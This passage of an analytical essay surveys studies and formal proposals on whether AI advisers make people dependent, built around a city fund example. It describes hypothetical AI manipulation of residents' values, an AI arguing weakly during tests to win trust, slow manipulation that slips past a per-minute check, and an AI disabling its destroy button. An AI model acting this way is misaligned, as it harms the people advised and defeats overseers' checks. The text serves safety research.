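Residents under the AI's influence might not know it, so the city can't rely on asking them whether they feel in control. None of these studies asked that question, but they collected similar judgments. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, 76 to 87 percent of participants with a manipulative AI called it helpful, compared with 87 to 98 percent of those with the neutral one. Even in the financial problems, where suspicion was most common, at most 29 percent mentioned signs of a hidden motive. The researchers hadn't asked about motives, so others may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

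Noticing a bias may not be enough to resist it. Among the participants whom Fisher and colleagues gave a biased AI, 54 percent recognized that it was biased, and the AI influenced them about as much as it influenced the others. This is weak evidence, because the groups were small and the researchers asked about bias only after the conversations, so some people may have recognized the bias only once it had affected them.

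Experiments that tell people about a bias give a more hopeful result. The warning that Orchinik and Rand tested roughly halved an AI's effect on political attitudes. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and persuaded them less when they perceived it as politically biased. There it was arguing for the consensus among economists, so suspicion made people less likely to accept good information. A resident who distrusts the AI may be more independent of it but also make worse decisions.

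User satisfaction is no better as a guide. In *Who's in Charge?*, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their own values, probably because many already regretted it.

### What no study has covered yet

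In all of these experiments, the researchers told the AI what goal to pursue. That tests preferences someone has thought of, but the independence test also covers preferences the AI may acquire later. An AI that came to want the road after retraining might pursue it more persistently, or in ways that are harder to notice, than one that had just been told to argue for it. The city could test copies of the AI retrained to want each project, but it couldn't do this for a preference nobody had foreseen.

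The AI in the experiments could only talk, but an AI that works for a city might also schedule meetings, handle payments or decide which contractors hear about a project. A small effect in conversation doesn't mean that the AI would have a small effect if it could do those things too.

The stakes were low as well. Participants divided imaginary budgets, gave up small bonuses or signed petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their results on petitions may not extend to more serious decisions. People might check advice more carefully before spending a city's money, but an AI that cared about the result would also have more reason to influence them, so it isn't clear whether the gap would be larger or smaller with higher stakes.

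Most of the conversations lasted less than ten minutes. In the American election experiment, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, participants exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI. A resident might work with the same AI for years and gradually stop checking its briefings, as Oberman's driver stopped checking the directions. Measuring the effect of one conversation a month later shows how long the effect lasts, but not how dependence builds up over hundreds of conversations.

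Finally, an AI may behave differently when it suspects a test. If it wanted to keep its influence, it could argue weakly during the experiment so that the city would measure a small gap and trust the handover. Running experiments during the city's ordinary work would make them harder to recognize, but it would also let an AI with a randomly chosen goal influence how the city spends real money.

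## Reducing dependence when it cannot be measured

A city that can't run such experiments, or doesn't trust their results, could try to make the AI's later wishes matter less. It could have the AI plan for its own corruption, penalize it for changing people's values, remove its reasons for influencing them, or keep it away from the choice of recipient. These methods don't require knowing how a particular resident would respond to a different AI, but each leaves some dependence.

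### Planning for an AI that turns hostile

An AI that expects to keep helping people has little reason to prepare them for when its help ends. In one of Heitzig and Potham's toy models, an AI that maximizes human power usually lets a person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying the AI would permanently end its help to that person.

They suggest discouraging an AI from making people depend on it by building its possible failure into its model of the world. In a mild version, the AI assumes it may stop working at any step. In a harsher version, it assumes it may become permanently corrupted and start minimizing human power. They also mention an AI that starts acting at random. Such an AI would rarely produce a convincing false briefing, so planning for this failure protects people from breakdowns more than from manipulation.

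Suppose the AI can set up the fund in two ways. Under plan A, the AI handles all the paperwork and the resident can choose among ten projects, but a hostile AI could block all but one. Under plan B, city staff handle the paperwork and the resident can choose among six projects whatever the AI does. A guaranteed choice among k projects is worth log₂ k bits, so plan A is worth 3.32 bits with a helpful AI and 0 bits with a hostile one, while plan B is always worth 2.58 bits. Let p be the probability that the AI turns hostile before the resident signs.

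The better plan depends on how the AI combines the two possibilities:

- If it compares expected bits, plan B wins when (1 − p) × 3.32 < 2.58, which means p is above about 22 percent.
- If it compares the average of 1/k, where lower is better, plan B wins when (1 − p)/10 + p > 1/6, which means p is above about 7 percent.

The second rule is more cautious because 1/k rises steeply as options run out. Going from ten projects to six adds 0.07, while going from six to one adds 0.83.

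Heitzig and Potham's formula for long-term power includes the second rule as a special case. It has three parameters that express aversion to different things: ξ to inequality between people, η to inequality between periods, and ρ to uncertainty. For one person and one decision, the formula reduces to

L = −log₂ E[k^(−ξηρ)]

where E is the average over what might happen. If the product ξηρ is 1, the AI minimizes the average of 1/k. As the product approaches 0, the ranking approaches the one by expected bits. If it is 2, plan B wins as soon as p exceeds about 1.8 percent. The designers' attitude to risk therefore matters as much as their estimate of p, and nobody knows how to estimate p well.

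Taken literally, the harsher version also makes a long hostile period look better than a short one. Heitzig and Potham reverse the sign of the power score after the AI turns, so that the imagined AI minimizes power, and reverse it again when they pass the total back to the healthy AI doing the planning. But their formula also lowers the total for every extra year of weakness, and the second reversal turns this deduction into a bonus. With the aversion parameters at 1 and no discounting, ten years in which the resident can get only one project score −3.3 under a healthy AI and +3.3 under a corrupted one. Designers could avoid this bonus by simulating what a hostile AI would do and then scoring people's remaining power with the original formula.

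With that repair, the assumption can give strong protection. If a resident could still get either the hospital or the road from an AI trying to minimize their power, no other AI with the same abilities could leave them with less. A partial result is less reassuring, because Plan B's six projects count the same whether they include a hospital or are all roads. An AI that already favoured roads could therefore offer six roads.

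### Comparing people's values with what they would have been

Planning for a hostile future doesn't stop the present AI from reshaping what the resident wants. One could detect that by comparing the resident's values with those they would have had if the AI had done nothing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI as influencing someone if it changes how likely their preferences are to develop in particular ways, compared with an AI that always does nothing.

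Harms made this comparison part of his 2024 formula for corrigibility. He multiplied the increase in human power that the AI produces by the similarity between two probability distributions, one for the person's values with the AI active and one for their values with it inactive. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1, and one possible formula for it is e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

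Suppose a resident would have been equally likely to favour either project, but conversations with the AI raise the probability of favouring the hospital to 0.9. Then D is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37, and the similarity is 0.69, so the AI loses 31 percent of its score. Because the formula multiplies power by similarity, an AI that also raised the resident's power by half would still increase its score, to 1.5 × 0.69 = 1.04 times its original value.

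Harms himself pointed out that the comparison discourages welcome learning, even a conversation about the history of philosophy. A reader objected that it would also stop the AI from defending people against other manipulators. Suppose a contractor floods the resident with misleading advertisements for the road that would have persuaded them if the AI had been inactive. An AI that helps the resident see through the advertisements moves the resident's values away from the baseline and is penalized. Harms agreed, and added that the AI couldn't even give people tools to protect themselves. In the extreme, it might manipulate people on behalf of whoever would have manipulated them in its absence.

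The baseline is also hard to define over long periods. People whose AI did nothing would probably switch it off and build another. If the second AI would have changed their values, the formula would reward the first AI for making the same changes.

Harms replied that the comparison should cover only a moment. He imagined an AI that tosses a quantum coin every minute and has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of freezing until the next minute. The resident's values are then compared with what they would be if the AI had just frozen. A resident who asked for protection yesterday would want much the same things after a minute without it, so the AI can provide the protection. The formula permits the changes that may build up over the years, even if they take the resident's values far from what they would have been with an AI that always froze.

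Unfortunately, it also permits slow manipulation. Suppose conversations raise the probability that the resident favours the hospital by 0.0001 a minute. After 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours, the probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, the same change as before. But the similarity for any single minute stays above 0.9999999, and even the product of all 4,000 similarities is 0.9999 instead of 0.69.

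Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for an AI whose users' preferences can change, and found flaws in all of them. One objective lets the AI satisfy people's current preferences but forbids it from influencing how those preferences develop. In most of their examples, the best policy under this rule is to do nothing.

Another approach judges the AI by the preferences people would have had without it, but this doesn't prevent the AI from influencing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it unless an AI encourages him, and he would hate the life once he had it. He would have kept that ambition without the AI, so the AI scores best by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there.

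Their own proposal allows influence if the AI's policy is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. This is close to Turner's non-obstruction and would allow much ordinary teaching. But it fails for people like Bob, who never wants to see conspiracy theories but would want to see them constantly once drawn in. Only inaction meets the condition under both sets of preferences.

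### Removing the AI's reason to influence people

Designers could instead try to ensure that the AI gains nothing by influencing the resident. Suppose an AI expects a score of 10 after the resident signs for the road and 4 after they sign for the hospital, so it has a reason to push for the road. Under utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong and others developed from 2010 onwards, the designers add a compensating reward of 6 when the resident signs for the hospital, so the AI expects 10 either way.

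The compensation covers even the losses that the AI causes by neglecting the hospital. Suppose the AI lets the hospital's payment system fail, so that it expects 0 after a signature for the hospital. The compensation rises to 10, and the AI loses nothing. Carey and Everitt describe the same failure for shutdown. An AI with this objective has no reason to maintain equipment that matters only during a shutdown, to make sure the human gives the right instruction, or to avoid building subagents that ignore the instruction.

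Causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016, corrects part of this. The AI calculates its score as if someone had set the resident's signature from outside. If the calculation gives each project a probability of one half whatever the AI does, the AI expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7 with both payment systems working. The table shows how the two methods score other conduct, assuming that an accurate traffic forecast costs the AI 1 in effort:

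| What the AI does | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps both payment systems working | 10 | 7 |
| Lets the hospital's system fail | 10 | 5 |
| Misleads the resident at no cost | 10 | 7 |
| Prepares an accurate forecast | 9 | 6 |

Causal indifference gives the AI a reason to be ready for either decision. It removes the reason to mislead the resident, but Carey and Everitt point out that such an AI also has no incentive to make sure the human knows what they need to know.

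*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the idea to longer tasks. Designers mark part of the world, such as people's political beliefs, as delicate, meaning it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good goal for. The AI then scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have after some default action. It still gets credit for effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

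In the paper's simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1. The short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way.

However, the same agent takes the short path if the person ends up in the river for some other reason. When Farquhar and colleagues made it act at random one time in ten, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then used the empty path. Similarly, an AI would have no reason to mislead a resident, but if it did so by accident, it could still take advantage of the result.

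The method also needs an estimate of how the resident's values would have developed after the default action. Experiments can't determine this beyond a single time step without further assumptions, so the designers must rely on a simulation. A city that used this method because it couldn't measure the resident's dependence would still need a good model of the resident.

### Learning what people want without steering the answer

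An AI that learns its goal from people while acting on it may try to influence what they teach it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whatever career a parent recommends. Being a banker is worth 10 and being a doctor is worth 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. An AI that picks a like-minded recipient for the fund does much the same.

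Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the expected result. An unriggable process keeps that average fixed, rather like the average form of the independence test, but an AI can still benefit from influencing it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is to win for its own side. Before the toss, it can reverse its goal, so that if it plays white, it will aim for black to win, and vice versa. The goal is still equally likely to be a white win or a black win. But the agent has a strong reason to make the switch, even if it can't predict the toss, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

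They recommend a stricter condition, that the learning process be uninfluenceable, which means the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't affect. An instruction to follow the note somebody put in an envelope an hour ago meets this condition. An instruction to follow the note that will be there in an hour doesn't, because the agent can write that note. An instruction to follow the note that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on does meet it.

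Armstrong and colleagues tested this construction in a small gridworld where either parent, if asked, would have said "doctor". The ordinary agent avoided asking. Until it asked, it treated both careers as equally likely to be right, so it went straight for the banker's money and scored 4.9 by its own estimate, but −0.1 by the correct standard. An agent whose goal was set by what the mother would have said, whether or not it asked her, went for the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

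For the fund, the AI could aim at whatever project the resident would have chosen if nobody had switched the AI on. It would then gain nothing by flattering them or turning their thoughts to sick relatives. But if the resident learned from the AI that an old bridge was about to close, and changed their mind for that reason, the AI would disregard their new judgment and keep working towards the project they would have chosen without knowing about the closure.

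The designers must also settle a lot in advance, including what counts as asking someone. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A city would therefore have to give up some of its ability to correct what the AI is learning, and that ability is valuable if the designers have made a mistake.

### Influence without an incentive

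All these methods remove a reason for influencing people, but an AI can influence people without having a reason to. Suppose an AI that wants the road spends its time on road plans. It fills its briefings with details about roads because that is what it knows, and the resident gradually comes to favour the road. If it had wanted the hospital, it would have filled them with details about hospitals. The AI never tried to change the resident's mind, but the resident still fails the independence test, which measures only whether the use of the power changes with what the AI wants.

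Farquhar and colleagues found influence of this kind in a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in whatever topics the system shows them. An ordinary system gradually made its users' tastes more predictable. Path-specific objectives slowed this drift without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because an accurate system keeps showing people the same topics.

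Removing an incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate part of the world is also stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare something delicate but stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people are used to pressure from many directions, but say stability is hard to prove. Fisher and colleagues' study gives some reason to doubt that these beliefs are stable, since its neutral AI also shifted people's political views.

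### Who chooses the recipient and how many share the power

The city could also change the rules around the AI instead of the AI itself. A lottery would stop the AI from picking a like-minded recipient, but only if the pool of candidates is fair. Suppose the AI draws up the pool and can ensure that 70 percent of the people in it favour the project it wants. The probability of a hospital is then 0.7 if the AI wants a hospital and 0.3 if it wants a road, so its preference still changes the probability by 0.4. Using an existing list, such as the electoral roll, would prevent this. Letting officials choose the recipient helps only if they don't rely on the AI's assessments of the candidates.

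Sharing the power among several people seems safer still, but it can make matters worse. The table compares one holder with a panel of eleven who decide by majority vote. It shows how much the AI's preference changes the probability of a hospital:

| Situation | One holder | Panel of eleven |
|---|---|---|
| The holder, or one panel member, always obeys the AI, and any others are evenly split | 1 | 0.25 |
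| The AI sways everyone slightly, from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.51 |
| A lottery draws from a large pool that the AI has skewed to 70 percent | 0.4 | 0.84 |

A panel makes the AI's control over any one member matter less, because that member's vote decides the outcome only when the other ten are tied. But majority voting amplifies the AI's influence when it pushes every member slightly in the same direction, or when a skewed pool makes each member likely to share its view. Giving each of the eleven people a separate share of the money would avoid this. An AI that swayed everyone slightly would then redirect a fifth of the money on average. The panel would also be safer if its members took advice from different sources.

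In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose ways to track who holds power as AI systems take on more decisions. Their model, developed at the research organization RAND, uses decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a question if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. They would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

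Tracking only the size of minimal coalitions can miss an increase in the share that include the AI. Suppose three residents decide on city projects by majority vote, so any two of them form a minimal coalition. If the AI takes over one of the three seats, minimal coalitions still have two members, but two of the three now include the AI. If the city then requires every project to be approved by the AI and at least one of the two remaining residents, minimal coalitions still have two members, but all of them include the AI.

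The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. An AI that could settle every question alone would be one example. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how close a society is to this state, because it could get there without any single step looking catastrophic. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend considering a minimum number of people for decisive coalitions.

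A minimum of this kind protects people's formal role but not their independence. If all three residents sign whatever the AI's briefings recommend, every minimal coalition still consists of two people. Moon and Boudreaux recognize a related danger they call agenda control, in which an AI shapes which options reach the people who decide. To detect it, the city would have to track both the votes and the projects that never reached the residents.

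They also recommend checking whether an organization could restore human decision-making if it had to. The city could have residents run the fund without the AI for one month each year. This would show whether they still could and help them keep the necessary skills. It would also show how much worse off they would be if the AI stopped operating, which the AI would otherwise have to estimate from its own model.

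### When the AI optimizes against the measure

These safeguards are harder to trust once a capable AI is trying to score well on them. Harms's formula for power failed for this reason, and the comparison of values over one minute has a similar weakness. The comparison would work reasonably well on an AI that changed people's values carelessly, but an AI that wanted to change them would learn to do it slowly.

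Heitzig and Potham propose that the AI maximize only softly. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the action's score in bits and β determines how strongly the AI favours high scores. Suppose it has a hundred ordinary plans with equal scores, and one plan that scores 5 bits more by exploiting a flaw in the measure. It chooses that plan 99.7 percent of the time when β is 3, 24 percent when β is 1, and 2 percent when β is 0.2.

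This caution would often make the AI unhelpful. With β at 0.2, the AI is still half as likely to choose a plan that really is 5 bits worse than the ordinary ones as it is to choose any one ordinary plan. Small risks also add up over many decisions. An AI that has a 2 percent chance of exploiting the flaw in each decision has about a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once in fifty decisions.

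The city could leave the measure out of the AI's objective and use it only as a check. But if developers keep retraining the AI until it passes, they are themselves optimizing against the measure. Suppose 10 percent of the versions they try leave residents independent and pass the check, and another 5 percent pass only because the check misses how they influence people. Then a third of the versions the city accepts will not leave residents independent. The city could catch some of these with another check that played no part in training or choosing the AI, but only until developers start retraining the AI to pass that one too.
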